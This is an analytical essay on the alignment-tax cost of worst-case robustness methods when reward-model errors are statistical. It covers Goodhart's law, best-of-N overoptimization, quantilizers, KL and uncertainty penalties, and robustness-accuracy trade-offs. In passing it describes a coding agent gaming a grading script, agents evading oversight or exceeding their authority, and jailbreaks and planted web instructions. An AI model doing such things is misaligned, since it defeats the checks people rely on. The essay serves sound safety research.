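# What worst-case robustness methods cost if AI proxy failure stays statistical

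## The question, the methods and how costs are counted

Worst-case robustness methods aim to keep an AI system's behaviour acceptable even when someone or something is searching for the conditions under which it fails. Four come up often in AI safety: adversarial training, worst-case guarantees, conservative reward penalties and restricted autonomy. Each uses computing power, adds delay, takes research effort or makes the system less useful, and usually does more than one of these. Part of the case for using them rests on the prediction that capable AI systems will work out how people measure them and target the weak points of the measurement. If that prediction is wrong, developers give up the same resources and usefulness for only part of the benefit.

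Nobody can write down "a good answer" as a formula, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A common proxy is the score from a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score outputs. An evaluator is whatever computes the proxy, such as a reward model, a software test, a monitor or a human rater. An optimizer is whatever searches for high proxy scores, such as a training algorithm, a sampling procedure or an AI agent.

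### A scorer with chance errors

The simplest optimizer in use is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. Suppose that each score equals the answer's true quality plus an error unrelated to that quality. The sampler uses no information about the reward model except the N scores, so it cannot search for errors. It still selects for them, because an answer can rank first by being good or by having a large positive error, and the error in the top score tends to grow as N increases.

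Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let X be the true quality and Z the error, both following independent bell curves. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error both average zero and have equal variances, half of any score reflects true quality on average. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will then have an average score of about 3.5 and an average true quality of about 1.8, in standard deviations of quality. A perfect scorer would have found an answer at about 2.5. The developer gets less quality than the score suggests but isn't harmed, because each extra sample still raises expected quality.

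Other kinds of error can have worse effects. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that when errors are independent of quality, the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. With Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, quality keeps rising with N. With Laplace errors, which have fatter tails, it plateaus. With still heavier tails, quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly picked answer, because an extremely high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality. If the errors are largest on the worst answers, even Gaussian errors can make the result worse than a random pick. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which analyses the competition between right and wrong answers, similarly finds that a Gaussian reward model can produce a decline when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

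This doesn't happen very often with real reward models, on the evidence of Gui and colleagues. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question, and looked at the highest-scored eighth of the answers. In six of the 65 combinations those answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing short computer programs. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two samples and had fallen by about six percentage points at 32. Using three others made the chosen answers worse from the first extra sample onwards. The low count is reassuring only for small searches, because a pool of 32 answers can't show what would happen with 1,000.

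### Four ways in which a proxy fails

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms.

Regressional failure is the bell-curve case above, in which anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects on its noise. It is unavoidable because every inexact measure diverges from the goal somewhere in the tail.

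Extremal failure occurs when selection moves into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The relation may have been a simplification that was good enough in the middle of the range, or the world may differ at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register.

In causal failure, the intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on a test, for example, raises the scores without teaching the students anything. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind.

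Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. The agent learns which metric the "regulator" (whoever does the selecting) will use, and acts so that selection on this metric serves those goals. Even weak selection by the agent beforehand can redirect the regulator's later choice.

Gao and colleagues applied these categories to reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized language models against the small reward models, the score from the large one first rose and then fell. This fall is called overoptimization, where raising the proxy score further lowers true quality. Well-behaved noise alone can't produce it, and they attributed it mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it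 stops helping. They expected no adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to carry out such strategies, and they warned that the trends might break with stronger models. Their models were from the GPT-3 generation, so that expectation doesn't carry over to the systems of 2026.

The benign premise is that AI proxy failure stays statistical. In statistical proxy failure, selection favours the proxy's errors or moves outside the range where the proxy was accurate, but no system aims at those errors. In adversarial proxy failure, a system models the evaluator and aims at its weak points. The premise therefore includes regressional, extremal and causal failure, and excludes adversarial failure where the adversary would be an AI.

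Manheim and Garrabrant define their adversarial category more broadly than this. They include cobra effects, in which a regulator ties an agent's incentives to a metric and the agent's efforts then make the metric less reliable. The name comes from the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Reinforcement learning against a reward model closely fits that description, even though the trained network may not represent the reward model at all. The benign premise counts a failure as adversarial only if the system models the evaluator. Under that rule, a chatbot that drifts towards long answers because length happened to score well is failing statistically, while a coding agent that reads the grading script and writes code to satisfy only the script is failing adversarially. Many real cases will be hard to classify because both kinds of failure produce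 high scores for poor work. Incidents during 2026 have already put the premise in doubt, but it is still possible to estimate what the methods would cost if it held.

Ordinary optimization finds a proxy's errors even when nothing aims at them, so some caution remains useful if proxy failure stays statistical. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in best-of-N sampling, a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), regards regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that developers can avoid by limiting how hard a system optimizes, keeping it stoppable, or updating the metric under human oversight. He is more pessimistic about causal failures. He doubts that trying to minimize a system's side effects helps, because the method computes those effects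 from the same mistaken picture of causes that led to the bad decision. He also expects causal failures to appear after deployment rather than in tests, because test environments are usually simple and well specified.

The other consequence is that human attackers remain. Even if no AI system had any aims, people would still write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and hide instructions in web pages for AI agents to read. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) separates competence (the agent did the task) from restraint (it stayed within the authority people gave it) and resistance (it rejected adversarial control). Under the benign premise, resistance still matters when a person is trying to take control of the agent. Restraint still has some use too, because an agent can overstep its authority by mistake.

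### The four methods and the threats behind them

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the current model fail, such as a slightly altered image or a reworded request for something dangerous. They add these inputs to the training data with the correct responses, then search again. The method is meant to protect against an attacker who chooses inputs to cause failures. Under the benign premise, that attacker can only be human.

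A worst-case guarantee replaces the search for failures with a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, the proof might show that a classifier gives the same label to a photograph and to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. The method is meant for cases where an attacker can search the set better than any tester. When failures happen by chance, developers can do less work by drawing ordinary inputs at random and counting the failures.

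A conservative reward penalty lowers the proxy score where the score is uncertain or the behaviour unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-N sampling under the name "pessimism". The method mainly targets extremal failure, which can occur without an adversary, so it keeps more of its purpose than the other methods do if the benign premise holds. Caution may also sacrifice little, because in the paper's Gaussian setting even a perfect selector's expected gain is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, or 3.0 for 100 samples and 3.7 for 1,000. It remains open how large the deduction should be. A penalty sized for the worst error consistent with the data will deduct more than one sized for the typical error, and only the presence of an adversary would justify the difference.

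Restricted autonomy limits what an AI agent may do without approval, through permissions, isolation from other computers, or human review. It guards against an agent pursuing its own aims, an outsider who has taken control of the agent, and simple mistakes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and calls for a limit on how far general-purpose AI may optimize. Its reasons are that loss of control is irreversible, that nobody can know in advance the point where a proxy will fail, and that capable agents have an incentive to evade oversight. Under the benign premise, agents have no such incentive. The premise also weakens the argument from loss of control, which in that paper depends on agents acquiring instrumental goals, but it doesn't make the point where a proxy fails any easier to predict.

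### Counting the cost

These costs are usually called the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned system over an equally useful unaligned one. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). His examples come mostly from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with the unaligned model.
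- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment: researchers' time, computing power, payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. He put it at about nine months for GPT-3 and about three with the tools available when he wrote.

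Leike also proposed a way to convert a performance tax into money. The tax is the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned model's performance. A model that always has to run best-of-2 does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, he calculated a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%, but a reader pointed out the mistake. The other 90% of tasks still use one unit of compute each, so the total is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 units, and the tax is 30%. In general, running best-of-N on a share p of tasks adds p × (N − 1) in compute.

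The conversion is useful but has two weaknesses. It assumes that more sampling will recover the lost performance, and Gui and colleagues' results show that this depends on the scorer. If quality plateaus below the old level, no amount of compute restores it and the tax has no finite value. Compute is also a poor measure of delay. Writing four answers in parallel uses four times the compute of writing one but takes hardly any extra time, while an agent that waits an hour for a person's approval uses almost no compute. Latency therefore needs its own entry, particularly for restricted autonomy and for filters that check outputs during use. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that such filters always add latency.

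Taxes can be negative. Human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model's prompt included a few examples. The tolerable size of a positive tax depends on the setting. Leike thought that 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch suppliers, but that a tax of 1,000% or even 10,000% could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of synthetic training data, also includes implementation complexity in the tax and predicts that developers will adopt low-tax methods more readily.

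Published figures for the tax measure different things. Sun and colleagues measure how far a model's score on a set of general tests falls after safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures only the usefulness lost on harmless requests, so refusing a dangerous request doesn't count. Neither measure holds the level of safety fixed, which makes it hard to compare a method that improves safety a little with one that improves it a lot. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sets a safety target and defines the capability cost as what a model loses in reaching it, or as the training compute equivalent to that loss. He also reanalyses public data on adversarial training of small text classifiers and finds that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would therefore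 need about four times the compute. This result covers one kind of attack on one family of models, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

A more abstract attempt at a definition comes from Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*. At any moment the internal state of a neural network is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction v in this space, and that capabilities correspond to other directions, which together span a subspace C. The tax rate is then

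τ = ‖P_C v‖²,

the squared length of the projection of v onto C. At τ = 0 safety has nothing in common with the capabilities and costs nothing. At τ = 1 every gain in safety moves a capability as well. If training may shift the state by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves all capabilities unchanged is B√(1 − τ). For a single capability at 60 degrees to the safety direction, τ is 0.25, and about 87% of the maximum safety gain comes free.

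In Young's model, part of the tax shrinks as networks grow, because unrelated features no longer have to share space. Another part remains because some skills, perhaps including persuasive and manipulative writing, overlap by nature. Young leaves testing these predictions to future work, and they assume that safety and capability are directions. The definition also covers only the average over ordinary inputs. Young says the tax for safety against worst-case inputs is probably higher but does not calculate it.

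### Net price

None of these measures counts the benefit a method brings if the benign premise holds. The net price is the method's cost minus that benefit, which includes fewer losses to ordinary optimization and protection against human attackers. The benefit can be negative, making the net price higher than the cost. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* maintains that training a model to defend itself can leave it less safe than before.

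Caution can also bring a net benefit. Gui and colleagues tested a simple form of it, capping the number of samples wherever an audit showed that the top-scored answers were bad. On the six combinations with that fault, the cap raised correctness by about nine percentage points compared with always drawing 32 answers, and it used less computing at the time of use. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under one percentage point. The audit adds work during development because someone must check answers for correctness, but where the fault exists, a developer would want the cap even without an adversary.

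Most methods will cost more than their protection against chance errors and human misuse is worth. Suppose a method adds 30% to the cost of running a system and that protection is worth 10%. The remaining 20% is an insurance premium against the possibility that AI systems turn adversarial. Whether the premium is fair depends on how likely that is and how much damage it would do, and we can't learn either from measuring what the method costs.

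## Theory of caution when proxy errors arise by chance

Chance errors partly cancel, whereas an adversary can make every error push the score in the same direction. Suppose a score has 100 parts and each part is wrong by +1 or −1. An adversary who sets the signs can make the total 100 points too high. If coin flips set the signs, the total will usually be within 20 points of the truth, and it will be more than 31 points too high only about once in a thousand times. A developer who accepts that risk needs a safety margin of 31 points instead of 100. With 10,000 parts, the two margins would be about 310 and 10,000, because the spread of a sum of independent errors grows only as the square root of their number.

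Selection reduces this advantage. If an optimizer compares 100 candidates with independent errors, the chance that at least one error exceeds the 31-point margin is about 9%. Lowering that chance to one in a thousand requires a margin of about 43 points, still less than half the margin needed against the adversary.

### A dial for the number of errors

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim built a planning method on this difference in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They worked on linear programming, in which a planner picks quantities that maximize some total while staying within limits. For some of the numbers in a limit, the planner knows only a range. An older robust method protected against all of these numbers taking their worst values at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how many to guard against, a number they called Γ. The plan must stay within the limit even if any Γ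 of the n uncertain numbers take their worst values. Setting Γ to 0 ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to n gives the older method.

If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability that the plan breaks the limit is at most

exp(−Γ² / 2n).

With 100 uncertain numbers and an acceptable risk of one in a thousand, this formula gives a Γ of about 37.

The price of robustness is the value the planner gives up for protection. In one test, the planner fills a container with the most valuable selection from 200 items, and each item's weight may differ from its listed weight by up to 10%. Ignoring the uncertainty gives a total value of 5,592. Guarding against errors in all 200 weights lowers it by 5.5%, to 5,283. Guarding against errors in about 37 of them lowers it by only 1.5%, and a sharper version of the bound puts the risk of overloading the container below 0.6%. Removing the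 remaining risk lowers the value by another 4%.

These savings depend heavily on the errors being independent. If each pair of the 100 errors in the first example had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum would be 33 instead of 10. Reward models probably have many shared errors, since a single network biased toward long answers will overrate all of them. Increasing Γ is a poor remedy for that bias when the developer could correct it directly.

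### Quantilizers

Bertsimas and Sim's planner knows how large each error can be, but a developer often knows only that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer for this situation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take or the answers an untuned model might write. It ranks these actions or answers by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

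No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution D. For any cost function c that is never negative, the quantilizer Q therefore satisfies

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q.

The developer doesn't need to know which answers do damage or how much they do. Suppose one answer in 1,000 does 100 units of damage, so a random answer's expected damage is 0.1. A 10% quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1, even if all the damaging answers have the highest scores. In that case, best-of-100 picks a damaging answer whenever it draws one, and its expected damage is about 9.5.

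Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected costs achieves a higher expected proxy score. For example, best-of-10 and the 10% quantilizer can each multiply expected costs by at most ten. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, best-of-10's average pick scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer's.

However, expected harm reaches the 1/q limit only if the harm is concentrated among the top-scoring answers. If harmful answers are no more common there than elsewhere, quantilizing and best-of-100 both leave expected harm at the base level, so a developer who quantilizes gives up proxy score without reducing expected harm. The case for a quantilizer under the benign premise therefore depends on whether ordinary errors make harmful answers score well, which they sometimes do.

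Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee is useful. He splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that the designer forgot to specify. Human demonstrations lose at most k on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only do harm, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the expected proxy score and the k/q penalty, so this lower bound is highest at an intermediate q. If scores follow a bell curve, the best q is about 3% when k is 0.01 standard deviations and about 18% when k is 0.1.

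Quantilization loses its guarantee if hidden benefits, as well as hidden losses, can be unlimited. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that this model suits fully general, autonomous tasks, because actions can have complex effects far in the future. Large hidden benefits in the demonstrations may be offsetting equally large hidden losses, and any change in the mix of actions might keep the losses and drop the benefits, so only exact imitation is safe. Carey shows that when hidden losses have a known maximum, either imitation or plain optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilization.

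MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes at every step of a long task, each step can make a harmful action up to 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply. Ten steps at q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans avoids the multiplication, but it requires a base distribution over plans.

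Carey also tried the method on three simulated games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scores by leaning forward, and an agent that maximizes the score falls over. Quantilizers did better than the score-maximizing agents in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. Most of the benefit over maximizing seems to have come from copying people.

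### Two worlds without an adversary

Whether caution helps can depend entirely on how the errors are distributed. One example is a comparison of best-of-100 with a 10% quantilizer on a pool of answers whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution.

The first world is the earlier best-of-N example, in which errors also follow a standard normal curve and half of any score is true quality. The top 10% of answers have an average score of 2.48, while the highest-scoring of 100 answers averages 3.55, so caution loses 30% of the attainable quality.

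In the second scenario, each answer has a 1% chance of a +10 error in its score, and all other scores are exact. About 63% of sets of 100 contain at least one flawed answer, which almost always gets the highest score but is usually no better than average in quality. Flawed answers make up a tenth of the quantilizer's pool, and the other nine-tenths have an average quality of 1.80. Using the quantilizer instead of picking the highest-scoring answer raises average quality by nearly half.

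| Average true quality | Best-of-100 | 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors in every score | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| An error of +10 in 1% of scores | 1.09 | 1.62 |

The two methods do equally well when about 0.4% of answers are flawed. At that rate, a third of the answers best-of-100 selects are flawed, so a developer can tell whether a system's flaw rate is above or below 0.4% by checking a few dozen selected answers by hand. The check works because chance errors aren't designed to evade it.

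A developer who knows how the errors are distributed can do better still. In the second world, an answer that scores above 5 is almost certainly flawed, because true quality exceeds 5 only about three times in ten million. If the developer discards those answers and picks the highest-scoring one left, the average quality is about 2.50. An adversary would evade this filter by giving the flawed answers scores of 4.9.

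*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a more general bound for rare, gross errors. It assumes that the agent can stay in any state, that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that a share c of the states show a false reward. The agent picks at random among the states whose displayed reward is at least 1 − √c. If at least a share √c of all states qualifies, then at most a share √c of the qualifying states show a false reward, and the expected true reward is at least (1 − √c)². This bound is 0.81 if 1% of states show a false reward and 0.98 if 0.01% do, wherever those states lie. Simpler ways of randomizing the agent's choices do not give comparable bounds.

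### How the tail of the errors matters

The +10 errors are a crude example of a heavy tail, in which very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the tail affects the correlation between measure and goal among the candidates that survive selection. Under a weak Goodhart's law, this correlation shrinks to zero and pushing the measure higher becomes useless, while under a strong Goodhart's law, it turns negative and pushing higher does harm.

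Except in one worst-case result, they assume that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly and never turns negative. Selecting a smaller top share stays productive until that share reaches roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If ε is one quarter, that share is the top 1 in 3,000.

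Errors with heavier tails do more damage when the goal has a maximum. The selected candidates' average goal value then levels off under exponential errors and returns to the unselected average under power-law errors, whose probability falls only as a power of their size. Gui and colleagues found the same pattern for best-of-N sampling. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. Under a power law, larger errors also tend to overshoot the threshold by more, so the poor candidates that pass tend to have higher scores than the good ones.

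For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting a share smaller than ε. That is a severe restriction. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the smallest share one could select is the top half, and even at 0.99 it is the top 14%. But if the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When the goal's tail is thicker, extreme scores come mostly from extreme quality, and the correlation rises to 1. When the error's tail is thicker, the damage can appear only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, with small errors, a strong Goodhart's law sets in only at a selection of about 1 in 4 million, which is far stronger than best-of-100.

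The worst-case result drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. The error still averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal's value is lowest. Selecting on the proxy then drives the average value of the goal down without limit. This happens without an adversary, so assuming that errors arise by chance does not by itself limit the damage.

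They also simulate a recommender system whose suggestions change what its user wants. The developer's measure underestimates how strongly past content shifts the user's preferences, but it still correlates at 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the one that scores highest on the developer's measure achieves a true goal value of 986, while the best version achieves 56,539. This toy model shows how feedback between a system and its users could produce very large errors by ordinary means, but it is not evidence about any real platform.

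### A charge for drifting from the starting model

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually add a charge for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the tuned model writes answer y with probability P(y) and the starting model with probability Q(y), the divergence is

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

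in units called nats. A 10% quantilizer makes each answer in its pool ten times as likely, so its divergence from the base distribution is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Under a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected score minus β times the divergence. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), so a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

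If a score is true quality V plus an independent error X, this factor splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). For a given β, average quality rises exactly as much as it would with perfect scores, and the errors only add to the drift. But developers often adjust β to keep the drift near a target, and then the errors reduce quality. With a target of one nat, average quality would be 1.41 with perfect scores, 1.00 in the first world above, and only 0.39 in the second, because flawed answers account for most of the permitted drift there.

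The split doesn't help if exp(X/β) has no finite average. This happens for every β when X is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little drift by making extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose that an error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average score and requires 0.08 nats of drift. Raising the probability of errors above 100,000 to 0.01% adds the same amount and requires about 0.001 nats. If the errors were normally distributed, the first change would require about 5,000 nats.

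If quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise above the starting level as the drift goes to zero, however high the score climbs. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing the penalty towards zero raises expected quality without limit. Similar results hold if the system instead accepts any answer that scores above a high threshold, although the proofs then need slightly stronger conditions on the tails and require independence in both cases.

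The catastrophic result shows that bad models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and drift are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which could still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about a fixed cap on drift, because once scores are large, a model's score can rise more if quality falls and its rare errors become more extreme than if those errors become less frequent.

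Limiting the range of the score prevents the catastrophe, but the limit can misstate the goal. A trading agent that earns the same reward for every profit above some level has no incentive to seek huge gains. If the limit also applies to losses, the agent has no incentive to avoid ruinous ones.

### What is known about real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text fragments, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on the Llama texts and the smaller model's scores on random strings both roughly followed a bell curve, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

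Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings with very high scores. The best string they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model and raise the average score by less than 0.03, which is very far from a catastrophe. However, the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, and both reward models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Light-tailed scores also suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

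If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, optimizing harder for the score should not reduce quality, but Gao and colleagues measured such reductions. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, with high scores going to features people dislike. They don't rule out that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavier tails.

When errors depend on quality, they can limit the average quality of high-scoring answers, even if the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal curve, and errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect only answers whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Almost all answers with very high scores come from this middle group, so their average quality can't exceed 1. If the same errors affected every answer, the average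 would rise without limit. In the counterexample it approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best answers in the group need the smallest errors to reach a high score. A test for heavy tails would not detect this problem, since the errors are light-tailed.

When programs are scored only as pass or fail, the score is bounded and can't have heavy tails. The test can still make chance errors, which limit quality but don't make it collapse. Suppose 10% of a starting model's programs are correct and pass, and another 1% are wrong and pass. The ideal KL-penalized model raises the probability of both groups by the same factor, so one passing program in 11 remains wrong however weak the penalty becomes.

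### One formula for reward penalties

A KL penalty penalizes every departure from the starting model, including departures towards answers that the reward model scores accurately. A conservative reward penalty lowers the score only where it is uncertain. Developers often estimate this uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. They may then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus some multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives all three rules from one formula.

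They treat the reward r of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution at a charge of β per nat of divergence. The worst average reward that the adversary can achieve, counting the charge, is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

As β grows, the adversary is penalized more for changing the distribution, and r̃ approaches the plain average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score in the group, and r̃ approaches that score. For example, if eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

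| Penalty parameter β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1 the approximation falls far below −1, the lowest score any of the ten models gave, so no reweighting of the ten scores could justify a deduction that large.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary's penalty and the KL penalty on the language model, mainly for simplicity. The size of the deduction then needs no separate tuning, and it grows as the developer lets the model drift further from its starting point. They note that the two parameters serve different purposes and need not be equal.

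The minus sign comes from assuming an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without an adversary, by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. For a normal distribution this gives μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. A developer who only wants the highest expected quality would apply neither correction and use μ alone, provided μ is an unbiased estimate.

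An estimate of quality that allows for error in the score already includes some caution. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. One answer scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The expected quality of the first is 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6, and that of the second is 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, so ordinary statistics favours the second answer without assuming an adversary. If proxy errors arise by chance, this correction is worth making, and any further deduction of σ²/(2β) is extra caution against something worse than chance.

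Good estimates of σ² are hard to get. A standard reward model outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Scoring with five reward models takes about five times as much compute, and the variance estimated from them has a typical error of 71%. Hahami and colleagues point to a method that needs less compute. It adds a statistical layer to the end of one reward model, so each answer needs only one pass through the network. Either way, the estimate has to be large where the scores are wrong. Reward models that share a fault will give similar wrong scores, and the formula will then deduct almost nothing.

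## Theorems on robust accuracy and the price of a guarantee

Unlike reward penalties, adversarial training and worst-case guarantees restrict what a model can rely on. Theorems about classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) show when this restriction lowers accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker can change each input by up to a fixed amount, ε.

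### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are much weaker predictors of y. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

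With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move all the weak features against the label. This shifts their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and makes the averaging classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 doesn't alter its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

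The theorem says that if the attacker may change each feature by at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. To exceed 95% standard accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features in the one case in 20 where the strong feature is wrong. The attacker can make the other 19 cases look like that one. More training data doesn't help, because the trade-off is a property of the task.

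Without an attacker, giving up the weak features raises the error rate about 37-fold, from 0.13% to 5%, with no benefit. Random disturbances of the same size don't justify it either, because they cancel out in the average.

| Change to the weak features | Average of weak features | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 up or down at random | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 upwards in every feature | 50% | 95% |
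| 0.06 against the label in every feature | 0.1% | 95% |

The result in the third row can occur without an attacker. A new camera or a new group of users could shift every feature in the same direction, and the averaging classifier would give nearly every input the same label. But a developer can detect such a shift from the feature averages and subtract it, which loses much less accuracy than dropping the weak features.

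A reward model may resemble the averaging classifier if it adds up many weak signs of a good answer. Ordinary optimization pushes all those signs up together, much as the attacker does, but usually less far. The attacker shifts the average by six times its standard deviation. If the features of sampled answers vary independently, best-of-100 sampling raises the average by about 2.5 standard deviations, and raising it by six would take about a billion samples. Training could shift the features that far, but only with a KL divergence of 18 nats from the starting model. A limit of one nat allows a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. Limiting optimization therefore protects the developer without discarding any useful features.

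### Two parts of robust error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the errors that occur anyway from those that need an attacker:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right but whose answer an attacker could flip, because they lie within ε of a point where the classifier's answer changes.

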